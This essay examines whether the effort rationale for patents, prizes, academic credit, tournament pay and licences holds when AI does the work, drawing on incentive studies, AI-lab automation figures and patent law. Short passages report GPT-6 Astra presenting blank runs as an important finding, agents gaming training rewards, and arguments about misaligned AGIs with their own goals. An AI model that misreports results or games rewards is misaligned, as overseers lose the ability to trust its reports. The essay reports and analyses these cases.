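# Patents, prizes, credit, tournament pay and licences when AI does the work

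## Reward, effort and the argument that links them

Patents, prizes, academic credit, tournament pay and professional licences all attach a reward to work. People defend each of them, at least in part, on the grounds that the reward gets someone to make an effort they would not otherwise make. This argument, the effort rationale, assumes that a person does the work, but AI systems now do a growing part of it.

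A patent gives an inventor the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention for a limited time, which in most countries is twenty years from filing. In exchange, the inventor publishes how the invention works. Buyers bear much of the cost, because a seller without competitors can charge more.

Prizes come in two forms. An inducement prize is a reward that a sponsor announces in advance for whoever solves a stated problem. A recognition prize, such as a Nobel, honours a past achievement.

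Academic credit is the reputation researchers earn by having their names on a result, and jobs and grants tend to follow it. Under the priority rule, a custom rather than a law, whoever reaches a result first receives all or most of the credit.

A rank-order tournament pays people according to how they rank against rivals, not how much they produce. Promotion often works roughly this way. Several people compete for one senior post, and someone who narrowly misses it earns no more than someone who was never close.

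A professional licence is legal permission to practise an occupation such as medicine or law. The state, or a professional body acting for it, grants the licence to people who have trained and passed examinations, and can revoke it. Because the requirement keeps others out, licence holders can often charge more, and the extra income helps to repay their years of training.

### The five premises

Spelled out, the effort rationale runs as follows:

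1. The output is valuable.
2. The output depends on human effort.
3. The effort is costly to the person who makes it, and without a reward people would supply too little of it.
4. The reward raises the effort.
5. The gain from the extra effort exceeds what the institution costs.

The argument for a reward needs all five premises. It fails at the first if the reward is for something useless, and at the fourth if everyone ignores the reward, however valuable the output. When people did all the work, the second premise hardly needed stating, and most of the debate was about the last two.

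Other defences of the same institutions don't need these premises, so an institution could lose its effort rationale completely and still have a defence. One is desert, the claim that a person ought to receive something because of what they did, whatever the consequences. Another is sorting, in which a contest or an examination shows who is able, so that able people end up in the jobs where ability matters most. A third is responsibility, since a licence or a signature identifies a particular person who must answer for the work if it goes wrong.

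### A small model

Suppose someone earns r for each unit of effort e, and the burden of that effort, measured in money, is ce²/2, so each unit is more tiresome than the last. They choose e to maximise re − ce²/2, which means working until the burden of one more unit, ce, equals the pay for it, r. This gives e = r/c.

Suppose r = 10 and c = 1, and each unit of effort produces something worth 20 to society. The person puts in 10 units of effort. The output is worth 200 and the effort costs 50, which leaves 150. The payment of 100 doesn't enter this sum because it only moves money from one party to another. If the institution itself costs society 60, in administration, lawsuits, or prices that keep some buyers away, its net value is 90.

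The answer depends on how strongly people respond to the reward. If c rises to 3, the same reward produces only 3⅓ units of effort. The output is then worth about 67 and the effort costs about 17, so the gain is 50. The institution costs 60, so society would do better without it, even though the reward still raises effort.

The model so far assumes that nobody works without pay, which is unrealistic. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, add a second motive, s, to a model of this kind to represent a sense of duty, interest in the task, or anything else that makes people work without extra pay. Effort becomes (r + s)/c. With s = 5 and the original numbers, the person makes 15 units of effort, 5 of which they would have made without the reward. Additionality, the share of the output that exists only because of the reward, is then two thirds. The person collects 150, of which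 50 is a windfall, meaning a reward for something that would have happened without it. In the model a windfall is only a transfer, but in practice it can be expensive, because a patent raises the price of an invention whether or not the inventor needed the patent.

Rent is income above what was needed to produce a good or service, and it can exist even where additionality is complete. In the earlier case without s, the person earns 100 for effort that costs them 50, and would have done the same work for slightly more than 50 if the only alternative had been nothing. The remaining 50 or so is rent, although none of the output would exist without the reward.

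A payer who could see the effort and knew its cost could make that take-it-or-leave-it offer of a little over 50 for ten units. Usually the payer can't see how hard the other party works, and the problem this creates is called moral hazard. A patent office can't tell how many evenings an inventor spent on an invention, so it rewards the invention instead.

### Whether people respond to reward

The fourth premise is an empirical claim, and researchers were contesting it long before AI had anything to do with the matter.

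The best-known evidence for this argument comes from Safelite Glass Corporation, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, which moved its installers from hourly wages to piece rates during 1994 and 1995. Installers earned about 20 dollars for each window they fitted, with a guaranteed minimum of about 11 dollars an hour. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, reported that output per worker rose by 44 percent and that profits also rose.

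Only part of that was extra effort. In the 1996 version of the study, which followed 3,707 installers over nineteen months, Lazear first estimated the overall effect, which works out at about 43 percent, allowing for the month and year because storms and traffic drive the demand for glass. When Lazear compared each installer only with their own record under the other pay scheme, the effect fell to about 22 percent, and this is the figure that bears on the effort rationale. The rest came from sorting, as fast installers became more likely to stay and to join. The effect was larger after a year than at the start, which suggests it was not just enthusiasm for something new, although Lazear concedes that sorting may explain some of that growth.

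*Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives* (Shearer, 2004) found a similar gain in a field experiment at a tree-planting firm, where piece rates raised productivity by 20 percent over fixed wages.

Windows and trees are easy to count, though, which limits how far the results apply. Faulty windshields at Safelite tended to break soon after fitting, and the installer responsible had to redo the job unpaid and buy the replacement glass. It's hard to think of an equivalent for a scientific paper. Lazear concluded that the choice of pay scheme matters, "not that piece rates are good"; a firm that keeps hourly wages may have sound reasons, such as the cost of measuring output.

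Lazear also wrote that the Safelite data refuted the idea that paying people can reduce what they produce. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All*, found such a reduction. According to their 1998 working paper, 160 students at the University of Haifa each received 60 shekels for turning up and then took a 50-question quiz, designed so that the score would depend mostly on effort. Students with no further pay averaged 28.4 correct answers, while those who earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer averaged 23.1. The average was 34.7 at one shekel per correct answer and 34.1 at three.

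A second experiment sent pairs of high-school students from door to door to collect for charity. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, pairs on a 1 percent commission 154, and pairs on a 10 percent commission 219. In the model's terms, a small payment seems to lower s by more than it adds to r. For example, if a payment adds 1 to r but lowers s from 5 to 3, effort falls from 5 units to 4.

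The evidence for the drop is fairly weak. Both falls are significant only at the 10 percent level, and much of the fall on the quiz came from students who apparently gave up. Eleven of the forty students on the lowest rate scored under 16, compared with six of the forty unpaid students. Gneezy and Rustichini also asked 53 other students, who stood to earn a shekel for each correct answer by a partner, whether to give up a tenth of it as an incentive for the partner. Forty-six chose to do so, though if the drop is real, their partners would have done better unpaid.

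DellaVigna and Pope looked for the same drop with a much larger sample. They recruited 9,861 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had them alternate between two keys for ten minutes under one of eighteen sets of conditions. A rate of one cent per hundred points raised effort by 33 percent over no piece rate. A rate a tenth as high still raised it by 24 percent, whereas the 208 academic experts who forecast the results had on average expected 12 percent of crowding out (the loss of other motives when money is offered). Pressing keys is dull, so participants may have had little interest in the task to lose, as DellaVigna and Pope acknowledge. The effort rationale also depends on what larger rewards achieve, and raising the rate from one cent to ten added only another 7 percent. The model above, in which effort rises in proportion to r, therefore greatly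 overstates the effect of large rewards.

### Interest in the work itself

Psychologists, by contrast, have mostly studied how a reward affects people's interest in a task after the reward has ended. In the classic design, which Edward Deci introduced in 1971, one group is paid to solve puzzles and another solves them for nothing. Later, neither group is paid, and the experimenter records how long each keeps playing. *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) pooled 128 studies of this kind. Rewards for taking part lowered people's later willingness to carry on by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36, and rewards for doing well by 0.28.

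These results don't directly contradict the fourth premise, because the effort rationale is about what people do while the reward is on offer. They would matter a great deal for a career in which rewards come and go.

But the experiments have problems of their own. In *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2022) reviewed more than a hundred earlier tests. Esteves-Sorenson told Madrian in an interview, *If You Pay a Mouse To Eat a Cookie*, that the typical sample was 15 people and that no test reported time spent, output and productivity together. A researcher who looked only at time could therefore mistake faster work for lost interest. In Esteves-Sorenson and Broce's own experiment, volunteers tasted and rated cookies. Those paid 75 cents a cookie rated 62 percent more cookies than unpaid volunteers did. When the payments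 stopped, their output did not drop below the unpaid group's, though their ratings seem to have become sloppier.

Rewards may do less for the quality of work than for its quantity, which is a problem for institutions that are supposed to produce discoveries and sound professional judgement. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, a meta-analysis covering forty years of research, found that incentives better predicted how much people produce, while interest in the work better predicted how well they do it. *Don't pay the highly motivated too much* found that large payments strongly crowded out motivation among people who had a lot of it to begin with, but not among others. Many scientists presumably belong to the first group. However, in *The Effect of Incentives in Nonroutine Analytical Team Tasks*, Englmaier, Grimm and colleagues (2024) ran field experiments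 with more than 5,000 people who worked in teams on unfamiliar problems. Bonuses improved performance even in teams with strong motivation of their own, so incentives do not generally harm performance on demanding work.

### How large the response is

The same reward can also have very different effects on different people. Clemens and Sauermann (2025), in *Making the right call*, studied a Dutch call centre that introduced quarterly bonuses of up to 12 percent of wages for agents whose customer ratings passed set thresholds. On average the ratings did not improve. Highly skilled agents did better, while less skilled agents got no better ratings and spent longer on each call. Clemens and Sauermann suggest that the thresholds cost the weaker agents too much effort to be worth chasing. (The firm had already been paying annual bonuses of up to 8 percent on the basis of appraisals, so this was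 a change of incentive and not a first one.)

The effect of pay on effort also varies by country. In *Motivating effect of monetary over psychological incentives is stronger in WEIRD cultures*, Medvedev, Davenport and colleagues tested 8,133 people in six countries. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. In one experiment, people judged whether images showed a building and could stop after ten without losing their basic pay. Extra pay per image raised effort by 109.5 percent in Britain and 19.9 percent in China, compared with conditions that offered no extra money. The British participants came from a paid-work platform and the Chinese ones from student networks, which may account for part of that gap. Later experiments recruited only through work platforms and adjusted pay for local purchasing power. Across the whole project, money still had the larger advantage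 in Britain and the United States.

The most serious challenge to the fourth premise comes from pooling the economists' own experiments. In *Financial Incentives and Performance*, Cala, Havranek and colleagues (2022) collected 1,568 estimates from 44 studies, covering school grades, blood donation, games and paid work, and corrected them for publication bias. An imprecise study needs a large estimate to reach statistical significance, so if researchers and journals prefer significant results, large estimates will be overrepresented among imprecise studies. The correction uses that pattern to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. For field experiments, the corrected effect was about zero in every setting they examined. For laboratory experiments, it was a partial correlation of 0.07, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.14.

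Lazear's overall estimate for Safelite, a rise in output of more than 40 percent, converts to a partial correlation of roughly 0.2 under the same formula, so 0.07 could still be a change that an employer would notice. The zero estimates from the field are harder to explain away. They don't overturn the Safelite result, but they do mean that anyone who defends a costly reward on grounds of effort needs evidence that this reward raises these people's effort, and by enough to cover the 60.

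## How the argument fails when AI does the work

How much AI weakens the effort rationale depends on how much of the work a person still does. AI assists when a chemist uses it to look up reactions and check her calculations but designs the experiment herself. It produces under human direction when she describes the compound she wants, leaves the system to design the experiments, and checks the results. It produces alone when it picks the problem, solves it and delivers the result without human direction. One project can mix these cases, because a person may direct the project while an AI system completes many of the tasks alone.

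### How much of the work AI does

The most detailed figures come from AI companies and concern their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that its Claude models led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings from Anthropic's own models.

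*Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品* (吕, 2026) defines "led" to mean that people set a high-level goal and Claude does most of the work from start to finish, while people supervise, check and make the final decisions. For example, an engineer gives Claude a report of an overnight data failure and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the job and writes an explanation. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but none of the work was fully autonomous. Anthropic concedes that the line between collaborating and leading is subjective.

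OpenAI describes a similar division of labour. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge the results. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks that involved running trained models.

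The research institute Epoch AI got much worse results when it tried to automate its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November on tasks that Epoch's staff do, and none met the standard for an employee on any task. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 82 percent. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explained, after an earlier round in October, why a partial score is still a fail. One model, GPT-6 Astra, ran a pilot experiment with the limit on answer length set so low that 22 percent of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these blanks as an important finding about the systems it was testing, an error that a person would have to catch.

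These results are compatible with Anthropic's. Anthropic counts work as AI-led even though a person supervises and checks it, whereas Epoch asked whether the work was acceptable as it stood. Epoch also drops tasks from the test once AI can do them. It removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, so "none" refers only to the tasks that remain.

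AI companies are not typical workplaces either. Fortune (2026) reported in April on an MIT study in which AI was more likely to fail than succeed at jobs that needed several steps, creativity or precision. It did worse in skilled legal and IT roles than on the text-based tasks of construction and maintenance, though models have improved since then.

The 26 percent figure does not measure the share of output that no longer needs people. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that "fraction of work done by AIs" ignores how AI changes the work a company does. If engineers give Claude thousands of small jobs that nobody would have bothered with before, AI's share of the work rises even though AI has not replaced any human effort.

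The speed of progress may be a better guide. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that METR's researchers attributed much of this to help from AI. Outsiders can't easily check the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

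For now, the case that most needs attention is AI producing work under human direction. People still choose the tasks and check the results, and it's an open question whether rewards designed for doing the work will encourage them to put effort into choosing and checking.

### Four failures

Once AI does part of the work, a reward can fail in four ways. Several can happen at once, but they have different remedies.

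The argument assumes that the output depends on human effort. That premise fails when the reward is a *windfall*, a reward for something that would have happened anyway. In the earlier example, a third of the output would have existed without pay. AI can raise that share to 100%, but only if somebody would have run the system without the reward, because even output that takes little effort needs someone to ask for it.

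*Lost information* means that output no longer shows who worked or who is able. The payer in the earlier model couldn't see effort and rewarded output instead, which made sense as long as more output meant more effort. Suppose a client wants ten units of work, pays 10 for each, and can't tell how the worker produced them. An AI system can make each unit for 2. The worker, whose burden is e²/2 as before, does only two units herself, because a third would add more to her burden than the 2 it costs to buy. She buys the other eight for 16. Her own two units are a burden of 2, so she gives up 18 in total and collects 100.

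The client receives ten units, as before, and might conclude that the reward is working. But if the client doubled the pay to 20 a unit, the worker would still do only two units herself. The price of the machine now limits her effort and the size of the reward doesn't affect it, so the premise that the reward raises effort no longer holds.

When output reveals less about ability, piece rates also become worse at sorting, which means attracting and keeping able workers. An able worker and a much less able one can both deliver ten units with the same machine. Sorting produced about half of Safelite's gain from piece rates, so this loss could be as serious as the loss of effort.

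*Discouragement* happens when people who cannot win stop trying, although their effort is still wanted. It breaks the same premise in a different way. Suppose a contest has a prize of 200 and each unit of effort raises a person's chance of winning by five percentage points. A unit is then worth 10 to them, and they put in ten units. If rivals with better AI reduce the gain to half a percentage point, a unit is worth 1 and they put in only one, even though the prize hasn't changed.

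Mark Daley describes something like this in *Research and the commodification of intelligence* (Western University), a thought experiment about universities. Grants go to researchers who have already won grants, and the winners spend them on more AI. Researchers without tenure or prestige become less likely to get tenure every year, because the standard rises faster than they can improve.

However, part of what Daley describes is not discouragement in the sense used here. His model assumes that AI's competence at research doubles every sixteen months while its price falls. If σ is above 1, demand for human research then halves every 16/(σ − 1) months. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily laboratories replace people with AI as AI becomes relatively cheaper. Demand halves every sixteen months if σ is 2, and every thirty-two if σ is 1.5. A young researcher who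 gives up because nobody needs the work has judged the situation correctly. The failure occurs when laboratories still need people to choose problems and catch errors, but those people have left because they couldn't win a contest in publishing.

Winsome Marketing quotes an Anthropic employee who says that on days when everything works, "I can't help but think nothing I do matters". On other days, the employee says, everything breaks and they don't understand why. One account proves little, but it shows how someone can feel useless while their work is still needed.

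A *misdirected reward* goes to someone whose behaviour it does not change. For example, a hospital might pay its radiologists a bonus for faster reports when the speed depends on software that administrators chose and another company built. A windfall also fails to raise effort, but in that case nobody needs to be paid, whereas the hospital might well get faster reports by paying the software company.

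AI can also weaken the premise that the output is valuable. Daley points out that as laboratories flood journals with AI-assisted papers, each additional paper is worth less, because readers and reviewers have no more time than before.

### The model with a machine in it

The last premise, that the gain exceeds the institution's cost, needs a new calculation. In the original example, the institution cost 60 and still left society 90 better off.

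Suppose an AI system now makes the same output, worth 200, at a cost of 20, whether or not anyone gets a reward. Society has 180 without the institution and 120 with it. The institution used to provide a net benefit of 90 but now does net harm of 60, even though it costs no more and is run no worse than before.

The running cost of 20 leaves out the cost of building the machine. Suppose building it costs 100, and developers do so only when the institution protects its output. Without the institution, there is no machine and society gets nothing. With it, society gets 200, minus 20 to run the machine, 100 to build it and 60 for the institution, so the institution is again worth 20. The developer must receive at least 120 to cover its costs, more than the 100 the human worker used to collect.

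The result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody would build the machine without the institution. Let p be the probability that somebody would. The machine yields 80 after the costs of building and running it, so society can expect 80p without the institution, compared with 20 with it. The institution is therefore worth keeping only if p is below one quarter.

### Paying investors, developers and the people who direct AI

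The best reply on behalf of these institutions builds on that second calculation. On this view, rewards still work, but they now change the behaviour of the investor who pays for the machine, the developer who builds it, or the person who directs it, rather than that of the worker.

Investors do respond to the prospect of income. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at 105 billion dollars a year by August 2026, up from 30 billion at the start of the year. (The two companies count sales through cloud providers differently, which inflates Anthropic's figure relative to OpenAI's.) The update describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, revenue and the investment it motivates pay for more computing power, and computing power makes AI better. Private investment in AI grew by 127.5 percent in 2025, according to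 Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026). 吕 reported that Jasjeet Sekhon, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, said current AI revenue could not support the sums companies were investing, but that it would be unwise not to bet on AI that improves itself.

None of this is evidence that investors respond to patents, prizes, academic credit, promotions or licences. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue by selling access to general-purpose models. Some of the value of a patent or prize reaches them, because customers who hope to win one will pay more for the models. But if several developers sell similar models, competition pushes the price towards the cost of running them, and customers keep most of the reward.

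Any one institution also accounts for only part of what customers will pay. Suppose a machine costs 100 to build, and ten industries each pay 20 above running costs to use it. If one industry loses its protection and stops paying, the other nine still contribute 180, so the machine gets built anyway. For that industry, p is therefore close to one and the reward is a windfall.

The reply is much stronger when an output has a large cost of its own that no other customer shares. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that as the cost of producing another hypothesis approaches zero, the money and equipment to test it become scarce. They cite an estimate of 2.6 billion dollars to bring a new drug to market. A molecule that an AI system designs overnight may still need a decade of trials. If the 100 in the model is the cost of testing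 this particular drug, and rivals could copy the drug once someone had tested it, then p is quite plausibly below one quarter, and the reward pays for the trials rather than the idea.

The evidence from OpenAI and Epoch suggests that the effort of people who direct AI is still necessary, though it may become less so. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* described an experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026.

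Even while directing AI still takes effort, the old reward may be the wrong one. The worker who bought eight of her ten units gave up 18 and collected 100. If her only alternative was worth nothing, slightly more than 18 would have been enough to get her to do the work, so about 82 of the 100 was rent. Payment by output may also encourage the wrong kind of effort. A supervisor who earns a fee for each finished report has little reason to spend an afternoon finding out why a fifth of the runs came back blank.

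The reply therefore still supports some rewards, but their defenders now have to show that a fund would not have financed the trial, or a developer would not have built the system, without the reward. Evidence about window fitters and tree planters no longer helps them. Some rewards are also hard to pass on to whoever pays for the machine. A medical licence, for example, belongs to one person and can't be sold to a company as a patent can. Where the reward does move from workers to the owners of machines, power may move with it, which matters for the claim about gradual disempowerment.

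### Training rewards and incentives

The AI system itself could also be the party that responds to the incentive. Developers already talk about rewarding AI, but they mean something different from paying a worker.

A training reward is a score that software gives a system's outputs during training. The software then adjusts the system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The system doesn't have to know about the score or look forward to it, and it has nothing to spend afterwards. An incentive works through anticipation, so the recipient has to learn of the offer, believe in it, and have a goal the payment would serve. If a government lengthens the term of patents, no system's parameters change. The longer term could be an incentive for a system only if the system had a use for the royalties and was entitled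 to keep them.

The effort rationale also assumes that effort is a burden to whoever makes it. The nearest thing to effort in an AI system is computation, which the system's owner or user pays for. Udinmwen reported bills of up to 23,000 dollars a day for coding agents. An ordinary reward can get more work out of such a system because the owner or user responds to it by paying for more computation.

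Training rewards are not payments, but they share one weakness with piece rates. Tomašev and colleagues note that autonomous agents are good at finding ways to earn the reward their developers specified without achieving what the developers wanted. Developers can correct this by improving the scoring, much as Safelite made installers redo faulty windshields.

### Economic rights for AI

Future systems might have goals that money would serve. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein think this likely. In the *Virginia Law Review* (2026), they propose that AIs should be able to make contracts, hold property and bring basic tort claims, which are lawsuits over harm. Their main concern is safety. They argue that without such rights, humans and powerful AIs would each do best by disabling or destroying the other, even if that meant heavy losses, whereas parties that can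 trade have something to lose from a conflict. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they note that non-humans such as corporations and states already have these rights.

Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* makes an economic case for AI rights that applies the effort rationale to the AI itself. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it means systems with human-level intelligence and agency that are also partly misaligned, so they sometimes pursue goals people don't want. It argues that an AGI that owns nothing will have no more reason to work hard than a serf, because someone else takes whatever it produces. If the AGI could keep some of the proceeds and use them for its own goals, it would work harder and invent more.

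Salib and Goldstein describe two further benefits of freeing AGI. A free AGI would go where its work was most valuable, whereas OpenAI would be very unlikely to let its best models work for Anthropic. A free AGI could also be held responsible for its own contracts and any harm it caused. As historical evidence, they cite Markevich and Zhuravskaya, who found that the end of Russian serfdom raised industrial output by between 39 and 86 percent and total output by nearly 18 percent.

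The comparison with serfs is the weakest part of the case. A landowner could not change what a serf wanted, but a developer can retrain a system that shirks. Salib and Goldstein answer that alignment is an unsolved problem and that surveillance and punishment would be harder with AGIs than with people. So the dispute is about how well training will work. If it can produce systems that work hard for nothing, paying them gets no extra work. If it can't, payment may well get more work out of them, but it also finances goals that people did not choose and may have reason to fear. Salib and Goldstein accept that risk because they expect trade to make conflict less attractive. Their post cites no experiment in which an AI system worked harder because it could keep the proceeds.

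It is also unclear who would receive the money. AXRP's interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025) covers how to tell one AI from another and how rights fit with stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a system's parameters in training. A developer may run thousands of copies of a model at once and retrain it a month later. If one copy earns the money and a successor with different goals spends it, the first copy has little reason to work for it.

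Developers might not build systems whose earnings they couldn't keep, so Salib and Goldstein suggest giving them a share. The reward then has to satisfy both the developer and the AI. Suppose the AI in the model will work only if it receives 30. The buyer must now pay at least 150: 100 for building, 20 for running and 30 for the AI. Payments between people cancelled out in the earlier sums, but a payment to an AI cancels out only if the AI's gain is counted too. If it isn't, the institution's net value falls from 20 to −10.

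Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that people would give something up. They imagine AIs consuming half of all resources and argue that faster growth would eventually more than make up for it, once the economy was over twice the size it would otherwise have been. If rights raised growth from 3 to 4 percent a year, it would take about 72 years to reach that point, and until then people would have less than they would have had without the change. Governments could shorten the wait by taxing the AIs and redistributing the money, as Salib and Goldstein propose for inequality in general, but the tax would also reduce the reward that was supposed to make the AIs work harder.

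## Patents

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a limited time, in exchange for disclosing it. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow explained why inventors might need this. Once someone has worked out how to make a thing, telling one more person costs almost nothing, so society gets the most from the knowledge if it is free. But then the inventor can't recover the cost of the work, and too few people will attempt it. Selling the idea privately is also difficult, because a buyer won't pay for an idea without knowing what it is, and once the inventor has explained it, the buyer already has it.

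In 1969 another economist, William Nordhaus, analysed how long the exclusion should last. A longer term makes some additional inventions profitable, but it also prolongs high prices on all the inventions that a shorter term would have produced. Suppose ten-year patents produce 100 inventions, and each year of high prices costs society 4 per invention. An eleventh year then costs 400. If each additional invention is worth 50 to society after all costs, the extension is worthwhile if it leads to ten more inventions, a gain of 500, but not if it leads to only five, a gain of 250.

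### When inventing becomes cheap

If an invention costs 100 and earns 10 a year under patent, the inventor needs ten years of protection to break even, ignoring discounting (money that arrives later is worth less). If AI cuts the cost to 5, half a year is enough. The other 19.5 years of a twenty-year patent are a windfall, because the inventor would have gone ahead without them. If the high price makes buyers give up uses worth 4 a year (the monopoly loss), those years cost society 78. Before AI, the term was already too long for this invention, but the ten surplus years cost only 40.

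An inventor who needs only six months without competitors might not need a patent, because reaching the market that much earlier could be enough. All twenty years of a patent would then be a windfall. But rivals also have AI, and may take weeks to copy what used to take them a year.

Trials and marketing add 80, which brings the total to 85, so the inventor needs 8.5 years of protection even though the idea itself cost almost nothing. Most of the disagreement about patents on AI's inventions is about how much trials and marketing cost, and whether a patent is the right way to cover that cost.

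### Inventing, commercialising and licensing

De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman (2023), in *AI-Generated Inventions*, considered the extreme case of a machine that invents on its own at no cost. They examined whether patents on its output would still help encourage invention, bring inventions to market and transfer technology between firms.

An AI system doesn't need an incentive to invent, but its developer has to pay for building it. A patent on the system itself might be enough to cover that cost, in which case patents on its inventions would be a windfall. De Rassenfosse and colleagues leave this open, since the answer depends on what the system costs and what its owner could earn without patents on its inventions. It now looks fairly clear that general-purpose models don't need those patents, because developers build them for customers in many industries. But drug patents may be the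 only source of income for a system that can only design drugs.

Their case for patents is stronger for commercialisation, by which they mean everything between having the idea and selling the product, including safety trials. A firm has little reason to spend money developing a product that its competitors can then sell too. Their evidence is the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which let American universities patent inventions from federally funded research and license them exclusively. Before the Act, the government generally kept the title to such inventions and licensed them to anyone who asked. Companies had licensed fewer than 5 percent of the 28,000 patents that federal agencies held, compared with 25 to 30 percent of the patents for which the government had let a company keep the title.

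These figures don't isolate the effect of exclusivity, however. Companies presumably kept title to inventions they already expected to use and left the rest to the government. University patenting and licensing revenue rose after 1980, which de Rassenfosse and colleagues take as a sign that firms were using more of the inventions. But revenue would also have risen if universities had started charging for knowledge they used to give away.

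The argument about technology transfer starts from Arrow's observation that ideas are hard to sell, because an inventor who describes an idea to a possible buyer may lose it. A patent lets the inventor describe it safely, and because patent offices publish applications, buyers can also search for inventors. Hegde and Luo, whose study de Rassenfosse and colleagues cite, found that licensing deals happened sooner once the United States began publishing applications eighteen months after filing instead of when the patent was granted. Technology transfer matters only if one firm invents and another makes the product. About 12 to 16 percent of American patents change owners at some point. De Rassenfosse and colleagues speculate that the share will grow, because building a machine that invents and running a factory take very different skills.

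They conclude with an "uneasy case" for allowing the patents. De Rassenfosse's later paper, *Patents after the Invention Machine* (2026), puts more weight on the danger of windfalls. He argues that the debate about whether a machine can be an inventor misses the main problem, which is that once candidate inventions are cheap to generate, patents may give people exclusive rights over things that would have appeared anyway. He makes an exception for industries such as pharmaceuticals and biotechnology, where turning an idea into a product is still very expensive.

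### The case for recognising AI inventors

Ryan Abbott, a professor of law and health sciences at the University of Surrey, applies the usual reason for patents to AI's inventions. He expects people to rely on inventive AI in future and sees patents as the way to encourage it, according to Managing IP's *Experts warn AI inventorship debate will only heat up*. Bayındır and Danaher (2025) develop the argument at length in *Why We Should Recognize AI as an Inventor*. They propose that a patent name the AI as inventor and a person or company as owner. They give practical reasons for this and don't claim that AI has any moral standing.

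One argument is that patent law judges the invention, not how the inventor arrived at it. American courts used to look for a "flash of genius", which counted against the results of methodical laboratory work. Congress abolished that test, and under the current statute, how someone makes an invention does not affect whether it is patentable. This is a fair reading of the law, but it doesn't answer the economic objection, because a system that ignores how an invention was made also ignores what it cost to make.

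Bayındır and Danaher also argue that a patent on an inventive AI is not enough reward, because the AI's purpose is to produce inventions, and owning it is worth little if anyone can copy them. That holds for a machine that only invents, but it is less convincing for general-purpose models, which companies sometimes use for inventive work without patenting the result. R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know* describes a project in which OpenAI's GPT-5, connected to a robotic laboratory, designed and ran more than 36,000 experiments on making proteins. The project cut the cost to 40 percent below the previous best, and nobody filed a patent. OpenAI may have valued the publicity more than a patent, so this one case doesn't prove much about ordinary firms.

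Bayındır and Danaher accept that if an AI system can easily generate an invention, society should not bear the cost of a patent on it, and that patent terms might need to be shorter. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how often AI's inventions are cheap once the cost of trials and marketing is included.

### Whether patents raise research

All of this assumes that patents cause research, but there is little evidence that they do. Nordhaus's calculation depends on how much more firms invest when patents last longer. Budish, Roin and Williams reviewed the research in 2016 and found "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on that response, as quoted in AcaWiki's *Patents and Research Investments*. The response is hard to study because almost all inventions get the same patent term.

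Petra Moser's *How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?* (2005) avoided this problem by studying a time when some countries had no patents. Moser collected nearly 15,000 exhibits from the catalogues of two world's fairs, in London in 1851 and Philadelphia in 1876, which listed inventions whether or not they were patented. Moser found no sign that patent laws raised the overall amount of invention, but they seemed to affect what people invented. About a quarter of the 1851 exhibits from countries without patents were scientific instruments, compared with at most a seventh elsewhere. Instruments were hard to copy, so their makers could rely on secrecy. After the Netherlands abolished patents in 1869, food processing rose from 11 to 37 percent of Dutch exhibits. However, only a few small countries lacked patents, and their inventors could still sell or patent abroad.

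The same problem affects modern studies of changes in national patent law, which have mostly found little effect. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out that stronger patents in a small economy won't add much to invention there if its firms were already inventing for the world market. Surveys do show that the pharmaceutical and chemical industries value patents much more than other industries do.

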